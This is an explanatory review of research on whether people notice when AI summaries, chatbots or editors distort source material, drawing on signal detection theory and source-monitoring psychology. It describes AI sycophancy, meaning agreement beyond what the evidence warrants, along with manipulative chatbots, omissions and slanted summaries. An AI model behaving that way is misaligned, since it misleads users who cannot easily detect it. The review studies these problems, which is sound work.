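# Can people tell when an AI intermediary has distorted what they perceive?

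## What counts as detecting a distortion and how it is measured

People now learn much of what they know through AI intermediaries, which are systems that determine what reaches a person from a source, and in what form, by summarising, selecting, answering, recommending or editing. A distortion is a systematic difference between what the source contains and what the intermediary conveys. Research on whether people can detect distortions draws on the psychology of memory and perception and on newer experiments with chatbots and AI summaries. Its results depend a good deal on what each study counts as detection.

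Many Amazon product pages carry a paragraph headed "Customers say", which an AI system writes from the customer reviews. Suppose that most reviewers of a camera praise it, but a fair number complain that the shutter jams after a year. The paragraph accurately covers picture quality, autofocus and battery life but omits the shutter. To notice the omission, a shopper would have to wonder why nobody mentions reliability, or read enough reviews to see the complaint more than once, and nothing in the paragraph prompts them to do either. In *First Impressions*, an experiment on these summaries with 278 people, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) warn that users may be unable to detect this kind of selection.

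### Five forms of distortion and the evidence a user has

The nearest established term to "AI intermediary" is "AI-mediated communication". *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) quotes the standard definition by Hancock and colleagues, which is communication between people in which a computational agent works for one of them "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". "AI intermediary" is a wider category because the source may also be a web page, a database or the user's own notes. *RADAR* (2026), a paper on digital government, describes chatbots and AI summaries as a new layer between citizens and public information, alongside the cybercafé employees and accountants who have long explained official procedures.

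The change matters for detection because older tools gave users more to compare. A search engine returned a list of competing pages. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) points out that conversational systems merge searching, filtering and synthesis into one fluent answer. A user who wants a second version therefore has to look for it.

The easiest distortion to picture is a false detail, such as an invented date or a wrong dose. It appears in the answer, so the user may notice that it contradicts something they remember, another sentence in the same answer, or the source if they open it. If the user knows nothing about the subject, only checking will help.

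Omissions give the user much less to examine, because missing information "leaves no output span to inspect", as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Their automatic detector therefore replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should fall more if the summary contains the fact than if it omits it. Across four models, the method rated an incomplete summary as more likely to have the omission than a complete one 76 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 64% for the best rival method. Much of that advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for the effect of rewording. Detecting omissions is therefore hard even for software that is given the source and the fact to check.

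A human reader usually has neither. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in AI summaries of hospital records, separates judging whether an item belonged in the summary from judging whether the summary covers it. A patient can check whether the summary covers anything that comes to mind, but has to know the record to judge what belonged there. People also seem not to notice that they lack information. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave some of their 1,261 participants about half of the information on a hypothetical scenario, and those people still assumed that they knew enough. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, a cue about what might be missing can help, but somebody has to supply it.

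Selection can also make a complaint seem more common than it is. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) describes a review summary that included a complaint from some buyers about the smell of a brand of tennis balls. The product had more than 4,300 ratings, and seven reviews mentioned an odour. Shoppers could see the evidence by clicking a button labelled "smell", but they needed some reason to click it.

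Slant changes the tone of a text but keeps its facts. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) compared product reviews and news interviews with machine summaries of them and found that the sentiment changed in 21.86% of cases. For product reviews, the most common shift was from positive to neutral. The figure is mostly of historical interest, because the models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, are now several generations old and another language model labelled the sentiment. But it illustrates why slant is hard for users to detect, since they can see every word of a summary but can only notice the slant by comparing it with a different wording of the same material.

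Users should be best placed to detect a distortion when an intermediary alters their own words or records, because they wrote the original. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked language models to revise student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". After an edit for grammar only, the sentence said that the "drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", reversing its meaning. The student could catch this by comparing the edit with the draft, or from memory if the draft was recent. In a separate experiment by the same team, people who had let a model write much of an essay felt that the result was less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with it as people who wrote unaided.

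Unwarranted agreement, or sycophancy, occurs when an AI agrees with or validates the user more than the evidence warrants. The source in this case is the evidence that the answer should reflect. The distorted answer matches what the user already thinks, so the user lacks the usual warning sign, a clash with prior belief. There may still be indirect evidence, such as the system reversing itself as soon as the user objects. It may also give opposite verdicts when the user asks the same question from the other side, though few people run this test on an answer they like.

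### Noticing, identifying, attributing, resisting

"Detection" can refer to four outcomes. A person may notice that something is off, identify what it is, name the AI as its source, or resist the distortion, so that their beliefs and choices don't change. People reach some of these outcomes without the others, so they aren't successive steps.

People can correct an error without recognising where it came from, as an experiment without any AI shows. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017), 54 volunteers watched a film of a kidnapping and marked their agreement with 20 statements about it. The experimenters used hidden stickers to secretly change three of each person's answers, then discussed the answers with them. Participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, but only 8 of the 54 counted as having detected the manipulation, because the others who made corrections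 blamed their own misreading or a slip of the pen. They failed at what psychologists call source monitoring, which is working out where a memory or belief came from. Similarly, someone who fixes a wrong figure in AI-edited minutes but assumes it was their own typo has not detected that the AI changed it.

People can resist manipulation without noticing it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested aids against manipulative chatbots. One "just-in-time" aid reduced how often people complied with the manipulation, but didn't measurably increase their flagging or reported awareness of it. A study that counted only flags would have missed the aid's effect.

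People can also be influenced without recognizing it. Wang and colleagues had people rate products before and after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. The summary moved ratings more than the reviews did in about 27 to 28% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%. The comparison was exploratory, and "helpful" is only a rough proxy for "influential", so this evidence is a reason to doubt people's reports that they were not swayed, but not to dismiss them.

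People can also notice a distortion without reporting it, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that they missed it. Much of the evidence on this comes from choice blindness experiments, in which people pick one of two pictures and then have to explain their choice while looking at the one they rejected. Many do so without objecting. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured pupil size during such a task and found that pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person said anything. Participants also admitted afterwards that they had kept quiet about swaps they had noticed.

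The measured detection rate also depends on when people are asked. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people reported 18.9% of swaps immediately, and 60.9% when later reports were included. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found that people reported 16.9% of swaps immediately. In that study, 37.5% of people had reported at least one swap, and this rose to 75% after a general question at the end about problems. Immediate reports leave out people who noticed a swap but were too polite or too unsure to say so. Later reports may include people who got the idea from the question itself, and the only way to estimate how many is to ask the same question of people who saw no swap.

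### Signal detection

Any measure of detection needs two numbers. The detection rate, H, is the share of people exposed to a distortion who report one. The false-alarm rate, F, comes from the comparison group and is the share of people not exposed to a distortion who report one anyway. When one person judges many answers, H is the share of distorted answers that the person reports as distorted, and F is the share of undistorted answers reported as distorted.

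Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, combines the two. Imagine that every answer leaves the user with some level of suspicion. Undistorted answers produce a spread of levels in the shape of a bell curve. Distorted answers produce a second bell curve of the same width, somewhat higher on the scale, and the two overlap. The user reports a distortion whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. H is then the part of the upper curve that lies beyond the threshold, and F the part of the lower curve. From these one can recover both the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold:

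d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the curves. When d' is zero, the user cannot tell distorted from undistorted. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the user needs a lot of evidence before saying "distorted", and a negative c means little evidence is enough.

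A detection rate alone fixes neither quantity. If 60% of exposed people report a distortion and so do 60% of unexposed people, d' is zero and the reports are worthless. If only 2% of unexposed people report one, d' is about 2.3, which is very good. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) contains a real case, with AI models as well as people doing the detecting. One model caught 96.2% of AI-made portraits, against 84.7% for the human observers, and looks better until one adds that it also called 68.2% of real photographs fake, where the humans did so for 14.3%. Those rates work out at a d' of roughly 1.3 for the model and 2.1 for the humans. (The newest models in the study did beat young adults on sensitivity.)

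According to truth-default theory, which *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises, people presume honesty until a strong trigger, such as an inconsistency or a third party's warning, makes them doubt it. General suspicion lowers their threshold for reporting a distortion, which raises both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F). An intervention that only makes people warier will therefore look successful because they catch more distortions, even though they also raise more false alarms.

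Research on the Bad News game shows how long such a mistake can last. Players of this online game practise the tricks of misinformation, and early evaluations found that they rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) describe a re-analysis that separated discrimination from bias and found that, in all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of news in general and no better at telling true from false. One exception came from a study in India that used different headlines before and after the game without swapping the sets between players. When Seabrooke and her co-authors repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets, neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. Training can improve discrimination, however. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence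 Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports a gain in d' of 0.36, with no significant shift in the criterion.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the same formulas to people who check AI-written drafts. They write that "a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion" and recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the planted errors. They also address observed rates of 0 or 100%, which are common with few items and make z infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of reports and one to the number of items.

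### Why most alarms can be false

A hypothetical user with H = 60% and F = 40% has a modest real ability to detect distortions. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(40%) is −0.25, d' is about 0.5 and c is zero. If 50 of the 1,000 answers this user reads are distorted (5%), the user flags 30 of them and misses 20. The user also flags 380 of the 950 sound answers, so only 30 of the 410 flags, about 7%, are correct. Anyone who followed up these flags would have to check nearly 14, on average, to find one real distortion.

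*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which concerns systems that flag innocent people, calls this the base-rate trap. The same user does very differently as the share of distorted answers changes:

| Share of answers distorted | Correct alarms per 1,000 answers | False alarms per 1,000 answers | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 396 | 1.5% |
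| 5% | 30 | 380 | 7% |
| 20% | 120 | 320 | 27% |
| 50% | 300 | 200 | 60% |

The last row resembles a laboratory test in which half of the items are distorted. If 60% of a person's alarms are correct in such a test, only 7% may be correct at home, where distortions are rarer, even if the person is just as good at detecting them.

Moving the threshold does little to help. If the user grows more suspicious while d' stays at 0.5, H might rise to 80%, but F rises to 63% and the share of alarms that are correct falls to about 6%. If the user becomes so reluctant to raise an alarm that F falls to 9%, H falls to 20%. About 11% of alarms are then correct, but 40 of the 50 distortions go undetected. Greater sensitivity helps more, but even at a d' of 2, with H at 84% and F at 16%, only 22% of alarms are correct at the 5% base rate.

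Whether 7% is acceptable depends on the stakes. Peh and colleagues' rule for the best threshold weighs the odds that a statement is sound against how good or bad each outcome is. At a 5% base rate those odds are 19 to 1, so the neutral threshold in the example is best only if catching a distortion rather than missing it matters 19 times as much as leaving a sound answer alone rather than flagging it. That could be true for a drug dose, but it is hard to believe for tennis balls.

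### What different kinds of evidence can show

Memory experiments without AI give the tightest control, because the experimenter knows what each person saw and what they encountered afterward. These experiments can show how people come to report a suggestion as something they perceived. Experiments in which an AI supplies the false detail test whether this also happens with a chatbot or an edited image, and a control group that never encounters the false detail shows how many errors people make without it.

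In both designs, participants rely mostly on memory. If they are also given the original, researchers can distinguish people who cannot find the discrepancy with both texts open from people who never open the original. Steering, where an AI pushes users towards an option or opinion that someone else chose, needs a different method because there may be no single false sentence to find. Researchers ask users whether they felt pushed, but can interpret the answers only by comparing them with those of people whom no AI was pushing. In studies of sycophancy, researchers also have the difficulty of deciding how much agreement the evidence warranted.

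Observational studies of deployed systems have real stakes and natural base rates, but usually no record of which answers were distorted. Researchers can count complaints, but they can't calculate H or F from them without an independent audit. Trials of warnings, labels and other aids can randomise who gets help. They need undistorted items as well as distorted ones to distinguish a gain in sensitivity from a rise in suspicion. They also need a separate measure of belief or choice to show whether anyone resisted the distortion.

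## How the mind separates what it perceived from what it imagined

Reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. It fails, for example, when someone can't remember whether they took a tablet or only thought about taking it. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea in 1981 to explain how people tell memories of events from memories of thoughts, and why they sometimes confuse them. In 1993 Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended it into the source monitoring framework, which also covers telling one outside source from another, such as a tabloid from a news magazine.

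The framework may suggest cues that would help people notice a distorting AI. But most of its experiments were designed to answer a different question, and only some of its predictions apply to AI distortion.

### Inferring where a memory came from

Johnson and Mitchell explain in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* that people infer a memory's origin from the features they recall, because, according to the framework, the memory carries no label that records it. Memories of perceived events usually contain more sensory detail and information about time and place, while memories of imagined events usually contain more traces of "cognitive operations", the mental work of producing the image or thought. People also consider whether a memory is plausible given what else they know. For example, someone who remembers the rain on the way to the cinema and the colour of the seats will conclude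 that they saw the film. Someone who mostly remembers planning to go will conclude that they didn't.

These differences hold only on average. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so the features of real and imagined events overlap, like the two bell curves of signal detection theory. Because of this overlap, even a careful person will make some errors.

People usually judge quickly, by feel, whether they perceived or imagined something, and they accept a memory as real if it seems detailed enough. They can also reason more slowly, by recalling other facts and checking whether the memory fits them. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that week. People are more likely to make this effort when a mistake would be serious. They make more errors when they are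 distracted, short of time or willing to accept weak evidence, and when the possible sources resemble each other. Slow reasoning can expose a false memory only if the person knows something that conflicts with it, such as Frank's absence.

Images that take little mental effort to form should be harder to tell from perceptions later, because producing them leaves little trace. *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns* (Finke, Johnson and Shyi, 1988) tested this with abstract shapes. Some shapes appeared whole and others as halves, and one group of students had to imagine the missing halves. An earlier group had rated this as easier when the left and right sides mirrored each other than when the top and bottom did. Students who had imagined the easier completions were later worse than a control group at remembering which shapes they had seen whole.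 Those who had imagined the harder ones did no worse than their controls, apparently because they remembered the effort and could tell that they had supplied the missing half themselves. The easier completions may also have produced better images, as Finke and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate effort.

Other experiments they review support the same conclusion. People confuse perceived events with real dreams more than with dreams they deliberately make up. They also find it harder to separate words they imagined from words they heard if they imagined them in the speaker's voice. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people more often claimed to have seen an imagined object when it resembled something they had seen, and the error rate rose with the number of such lookalikes. When people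 mistake the origin of an experience, they tend to attribute their own thoughts or speech to an outside source. Healthy volunteers made this error more often than the reverse in the experiment described in *Monitoring what is real*.

Understanding a story can produce such errors too. Johnson's *Reality Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people heard that a spy threw a secret document into the fireplace "just in time". Many later falsely recognised a sentence saying that the spy burned it. The story never mentions burning, and the fire may not have been lit. Listeners had inferred the likely meaning, as anyone must to follow a story, and then remembered their inference as something they had heard. Finke and colleagues expected people to mistake an event for a perception more often when they had partly perceived it and partly filled it in than when they had imagined it from scratch.

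### Perky's hidden projector

These experiments test memory, so the confusion could arise long after the event. The psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky looked for it during perception itself. In her 1910 study, she asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall while a hidden projector cast faint pictures of the same objects there. All of them mistook the pictures for their own imagination. Perky concluded that mental images "must have much in common with the perception of everyday life" (quoted in Popular Science, *How does your brain know something is real?*).

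Perky's result suggests that people discount a sight if it matches what they are trying to imagine. A later study by Segal and Fusella, described in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, gave this some support. It found that imagining something made people less sensitive to real stimuli, particularly when both involved the same sense. But other studies found that imagery could help detection, and the reported effect weakened and eventually reversed in the century after Perky's study.

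Telling how people separate perception from imagination is difficult partly because experiments normally repeat the same task many times. Once participants realise that a real picture may appear, they start looking for it, and the experiment then measures ordinary detection. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by giving each person only one trial that mattered and recruiting several hundred people online.

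Participants looked at a patch of flickering visual noise and imagined a grating, a set of parallel stripes, tilted to the left or right. After each trial they rated how vivid their mental image had been, from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, a real grating slowly appeared in the noise until it was just about visible. For some participants it had the tilt they were imagining, and for others it was perpendicular. They rated vividness as usual, then said whether there had been a grating on the screen or they had only imagined one.

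Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models of how people might decide whether a grating is real. In each model, X and V are the strengths of the signals from the screen and from imagination, and α is a weight on the screen signal. X and V have separate values for each tilt, so imagining a left-tilted grating affects only the evidence for a left-tilted one. A person reports a real grating if the evidence for it, P, exceeds a fixed level, T.

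| Model | Evidence for a real grating (P) | Vividness of the image (I) | Real judgements when the tilts match | Vividness among people who judge a matching grating real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | X | V | No change | No change |
| Perky effect | αX − V | V | Fewer | Lower |
| Mixed sources | V + αX | V + αX | More | Higher |

If the brain keeps the two signals separate, whether the tilts match should make no difference. If it explains away whatever a person intends to imagine, as Perky's result implies, a matching grating should be harder to recognise as real. Under the mixing model, a matching grating should be easier to recognise as real, because the two signals add up and people have access only to the total.

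The results favoured the mixing model. Among the 272 people in the final sample, 41% judged the grating real when it matched what they were imagining, compared with 25% when it did not. In the matching group, those who judged it real rated their imagery as more vivid (3.12 on average) than those who judged it imagined (2.16), apparently because the real grating made their imagery seem more vivid. The model also predicts a difference in vividness when the tilts don't match, but that difference was not statistically significant.

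Participants might have mistakenly rated the vividness of the real grating instead of their own imagery, so Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment with no grating. They kept recruiting until 40 usable participants had wrongly reported seeing one, which took a final sample of 339. Those 40 rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did (2.8 against 2.29), although there was no real grating to confuse it with.

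The combined signal has to exceed a level that Dijkstra and Fleming call the reality threshold. In their simulations the threshold was 2.5, the average vividness of imagery. Suppose a person imagines a left-tilted grating with a strength of 2, and a real grating on the screen adds 1. If the real grating also tilts left, the total is 3 and the person judges it real. If it tilts right, the evidence is 2 for left and 1 for right, and neither crosses the threshold. In daily life imagination is usually much weaker than sight, so it rarely reaches the threshold by itself. On this account, people avoid confusing the two because of this weakness, not because they recognise their imagination as their own.

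One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers excluded 128 of the 400 people they recruited, including 73 who performed poorly on a later visibility test and 36 who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. The wrong-tilt reports are hard to interpret, but some may have been the confusions the experiment was meant to study. Another problem is that people who took a real matching grating for imagination had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials, not less. This is hard to explain with a single fixed threshold, but it is what one would expect if vivid imagers set themselves a higher one.

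Dijkstra and Fleming do suggest that the threshold moves with expectations. Perky's participants lived when projected images were rare, so they had little reason to suspect one, whereas people used to screens need less convincing. (They also raise the possibility that Perky's finding was a fluke of a small sample.)

The end of Dijkstra and Fleming's own experiments illustrates how far expectations can change people's reports. All participants did 40 further trials in which they judged the tilt of real, faint gratings, and then answered the question about the tenth trial again. In the experiment with no grating, 204 of the 339 people changed their answer, and 89% of those changes were from "imagined" to "real". So about 180 people who had correctly reported only noise now said there had been a grating. They had learned that faint gratings were common and easy to miss, which made them more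 willing to report one but no better at knowing whether they had seen it. The researchers considered the delayed answers less reliable and did not analyse them in detail. Asking users about distortions only after explaining how common distortions are could cause the same problem.

### Confidence is no guide to the errors

People sometimes mistake imagination for reality. If they feel less confident when they do, they and anyone relying on their reports could use that to identify doubtful cases. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested this idea in two experiments with 102 and 111 participants.

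This time people knew that a grating might appear, and tried to detect it over many trials while imagining the same grating, a perpendicular one or nothing. As in Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues' *Mistaking imagination for reality* (2021), imagining the same grating made people readier to report seeing it. Their criterion, c, fell from 0.22 to 0.01 in one new experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the other, so they reported more gratings whether or not any were present, but their sensitivity, d', did not change significantly.

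People did not trust their "yes" answers less while imagining the target, even though more of those answers would be false alarms. If they had understood how imagination was affecting them, their confidence should have dropped. Instead, the levels of evidence at which they felt confident shifted together with the level at which they answered "yes". In the second experiment, their average confidence in "yes" answers even rose slightly, from 51.2 to 53.9 on the confidence slider. Conventional tests on the confidence ratings gave mixed results across the two experiments, so the conclusion rests mainly on the statistical model of how the thresholds moved, which gave the same result in both.

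Yet people had a fair idea of the effect in general. At the end of the second experiment, Dijkstra and colleagues asked participants how imagining the target had affected their answers, on a scale where 50 meant no effect and higher numbers meant it had made them more likely to report a grating. The average rating was 68. But participants' ratings were not detectably related to how strongly they had been affected, and were unrelated to their confidence on individual trials. The researchers suspect that people answered from general knowledge about imagination rather than from anything they had noticed during the task.

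Something similar could easily be true of AI. A user may correctly believe that chatbots get things wrong and still have no idea which answers are wrong. This is only an analogy, because the experiments involved gratings and imagery, but it is a reason not to treat general awareness of AI errors as evidence that people can detect particular ones.

### No single cue separates imagination from reality

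Brain imaging gives the mixing account some support. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (*Neuron*, 2025), Dijkstra and her co-workers report that judgements of reality depended on the combined strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that responds both when people see something and when they imagine it. Fluctuations in this activity predicted when people would confuse the two. According to *Scientific American*, participants were more likely to report the pattern they were looking for if they were also imagining it, even when it wasn't there. In *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, Nakamura and Lau interpret the result as a signal in the fusiform gyrus that higher brain regions monitor.

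The evidence on where in the brain this monitoring happens is thinner. In *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023) found only nine suitable imaging studies of memory for imagined and perceived items, with 172 healthy participants in all. Few regions remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The location matters less for the question of AI than the principle that the brain seems to judge the strength of a signal without separate access to its cause.

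Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, offer a reason why the brain uses its perceptual system to imagine. Someone who wonders whether a couch will fit through a door can imagine turning it to find out. The answer is useful only if imagination draws on what the person has learned about how objects look and move. A separate imagination system would need its own copy of all that knowledge, which would be very inefficient. Because the brain reuses its perceptual system instead, it has to work out whether that system's activity reflects the world or something imagined.

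They consider two cues for telling imagination from perception and conclude that neither is enough on its own. The first is sensory detail, which imagination often leaves out. For example, people can imagine whether a couch will fit in a room without imagining its colour. But they may imagine the colour anyway, and some tasks require fine detail, such as judging whether a new food resembles one that made them ill. The second cue is deliberate control, but images sometimes come to mind uninvited, and people also deliberately control perception when they pay attention to something. Both cues are therefore a matter of degree, and the brain has to weigh them against each other according to the task.

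This is close to what Johnson and her colleagues had argued about memory. A cue helps people identify a source only as long as it accompanies that source more often than others. If something new produces the cue regardless of the source, people who still rely on it will make mistakes without feeling any less certain.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

The experiments with gratings and imagined shapes test whether people can tell if a signal came from their own mind or from the world. A distorted AI answer comes from the world. If a summary contains an invented date, a reader who later remembers reading it on the screen is right. The framework treats testimony the same way. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* counts a colleague's description of an issue as an external source, alongside a film. All the internal cues, from visual detail to the absence of mental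 effort, correctly indicate that the information came from outside.

The cues that separate perception from imagination help a reader correctly judge that they saw a date on the screen, whether or not the date is accurate. Any distortion happened earlier, between the original document and the screen, and left nothing in the reader's experience that these cues could reveal. The cues therefore don't improve the reader's ability to distinguish distorted dates from accurate ones, which signal detection theory measures as d'.

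The reality threshold doesn't directly apply here either, because it explains how people interpret faint signals, and a sentence in a chatbot's answer isn't faint. There is also no reason to expect people with vivid imaginations to be especially bad at spotting an invented date, except perhaps when they picture what they are reading. Omissions are even less like anything in these experiments, since they leave no signal to judge.

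A better parallel is telling two external sources apart, which people find harder. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had two students take turns producing words while others listened. The speakers later remembered who had produced which word better than the listeners did. They could draw on the memory of having thought of their own words, while the listeners had to tell two other people's words apart without that help. Someone who has read both a report and an AI summary of it is in the listeners' position, and the task may be even harder if the two texts cover the same subject, share much of their wording and appear on the same screen. A chatbot that combines a tabloid story and a news magazine's report in one answer also removes many of the differences that could have helped a reader tell them apart.

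Those differences matter because people don't personally verify most of what they believe. Johnson says that courts, newspapers, universities and scientists do much of a society's reality monitoring, and calls them "our cultural frontal lobes". People use this work when they remember that a claim came from a court judgment and not from gossip. She also warns that too much scepticism would be as damaging as none. The same applies to AI answers, since most people who distrusted all of them equally would lose the benefit of the accurate ones.

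But even perfect memory for sources would not be enough to detect a distortion. A patient may remember that the chatbot gave a certain dose and still not know whether the leaflet gave the same one. Knowing the source helps only if it gives the patient a reason for doubt, and that doubt may fade. According to *Changing Memories and Changing Minds*, a review that compares memory distortion with persuasion, a source's credibility matters less over time because people remember the message better than where it came from. So someone who doubts a claim because a chatbot made it may take it for common knowledge a month later.

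The patient's task is closer to rejecting a false suggestion, as when a witness refuses to accept a detail that a questioner has slipped in. The patient has to compare the claim with other knowledge, just as knowing that Frank was absent showed that the memory of him at the party was false. Someone who consulted the AI because they knew nothing about the subject usually has nothing to compare the claim with.

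### Predictions that survive

If people judge whether a claim is accurate in much the same way as they judge whether a memory is real, the framework still predicts which distortions they will miss. They should be most likely to miss distortions that are vivid, fluent and plausible, because someone judging quickly would see no reason to doubt them. The assumption that the two kinds of judgement are similar is reasonable but needs testing with AI systems.

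Detail is the clearest example of a cue that becomes less reliable when people read an AI's answer. A detailed memory is a fairly good sign that something happened, because people tend to leave details out of what they imagine. But a language model can supply an exact date, a street name or a quotation as easily when the source lacks one as when it contains one, so specific detail in its answers would be a much weaker sign of accuracy. Effort also becomes less useful as a cue. The students in Finke and colleagues' study could use their memory of a difficult completion as a warning that they had supplied it themselves, but someone reading an AI's answer has done none of the work of producing it, so they can't use effort to tell its true claims from its false ones.

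How plausible a claim seems depends on what the reader already believes. A claim that fits those beliefs is unlikely to prompt slower reasoning, so sycophantic answers should be among the hardest distortions to notice.

Reality monitoring in its original sense also applies whenever users contribute something themselves. They may lose track of which ideas in a jointly written text were theirs and which were the AI's. They also draw inferences from what they read, as the people who heard about the spy did. If an AI summary mentions that a minister left the room shortly before a vote but omits that she had a medical appointment, many readers will infer that she was avoiding the vote, and some may later remember reading that she was. They will find no false statement if they check the summary.

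## Experiments on suggested memories and altered records

*Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene, 2024) describes the three stages of the standard experiment on eyewitness memory. People first witness an event, usually on film or in slides. The experimenter then gives them false information about it, often in a question or a written account. Finally, they take a memory test about the original event. The misinformation effect is the change in their reports after exposure to the false information. Researchers measure it by comparison with people who received no false information, or with details that the false information did not cover. A person who reports having seen something that was only mentioned or implied afterwards has a suggested memory.

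Participants in these experiments are much like someone who attends a meeting and then reads an AI's minutes of it. They can compare the later account with their own memory of the event, which many users of AI cannot do.

### A yield sign that some people never saw

Most of these experiments count how many people accept the false detail. Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the Unreal*, also tested whether people describe a suggested memory differently from a real one. They showed 175 students 20 slides of a road accident involving a pedestrian. For 90 students, one slide showed a red Datsun at a junction with a yield sign. The other 85 saw the same slide with the sign missing from its pole. Fifteen minutes later everyone answered a questionnaire, and the second group's last question mentioned in passing that the Datsun had stopped at the yield sign. After another five minutes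 the researchers asked the students whether they had seen a yield sign, and those who said yes described it.

Of the students who had seen the sign, 76% said they had seen it, as did 25% of those who had only read about it. The experiment had no group that neither saw the sign nor read about it, and some people would probably report a yield sign at a junction anyway. Suggestion may therefore account for less than 25%.

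The two sets of descriptions differed in several ways:

| Feature of the description | Saw the sign (68 people) | Only read about it (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 18 words | 25 words |
| Mentions colour, shape or other sensory features | 41% | 19% |
| Mentions where the sign stood | 59% | 52% |
| Mentions the person's own thoughts or attention | 3% | 29% |
| Mentions what the sign was for | 1% | 14% |
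| Contains hedges such as "I think" | 12% | 38% |

The suggested descriptions had less sensory detail and more traces of thinking, as the source monitoring framework predicts. They were also longer, which is harder to explain. The misled students used about as many words as the others to describe a white building that both groups had seen, so they weren't wordier in general. The difference in length also remained after the researchers allowed for the misled students' lower confidence. The researchers suspect that these students half sensed how little they could picture and made up for it with explanation. If so, the students had some evidence that their memory was unreliable and failed to act on it. Their average confidence was still 2.57 on a scale where 3 meant "very confident", against 2.84 for those who had seen the sign.

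A second experiment, with 177 high school students and a stop sign, gave similar results. This time more than half of the misled students said they had seen the sign, perhaps partly because each slide stayed up for three seconds instead of eight.

Schooler and his co-authors also varied the wording of the suggestion. They asked one group a question that gave only the sign's location, and asked the other whether the Datsun was the same red as the sign. In the second group, 58% of the descriptions mentioned red, compared with 38% in the first, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, a suggestion can supply the details that normally mark a memory as genuine.

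### Judging someone else's memory

Anyone who relies on users' reports to find out what an AI said has to judge other people's accounts of their experience. Schooler and colleagues tested a simple version of this task. In their third experiment, 16 students read 21 real and 21 suggested descriptions of the yield sign. The students knew how the researchers had obtained the descriptions and that half were of each kind. They correctly classified 60% of the real descriptions and 59% of the suggested ones.

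The judges relied mostly on how confident a description sounded and how much sensory detail it had, which are both reasonable cues. But they cited the witness's thoughts as a reason for both "real" and "suggested" verdicts, and none of them mentioned the description's length.

To convert these percentages into d', we can treat suggested descriptions as what judges are trying to detect. H is then the share of suggested descriptions that judges called suggested, and F is the share of real descriptions that they called suggested. In the third experiment, H is 59% and F is 40%, so d' is 0.23 − (−0.25), or about 0.5. The other values below come from the same calculation and are approximate because they use each group's average percentages instead of individual judges' scores.

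| Judges | H | F | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3, no hints | 59% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Experiment 4, no hints | 50% | 37% | 0.3 |
| Experiment 4, with hints | 60% | 37% | 0.6 |
| Experiment 5, no hints | 46% | 52% | −0.15 |
| Experiment 5, with hints | 52% | 43% | 0.2 |

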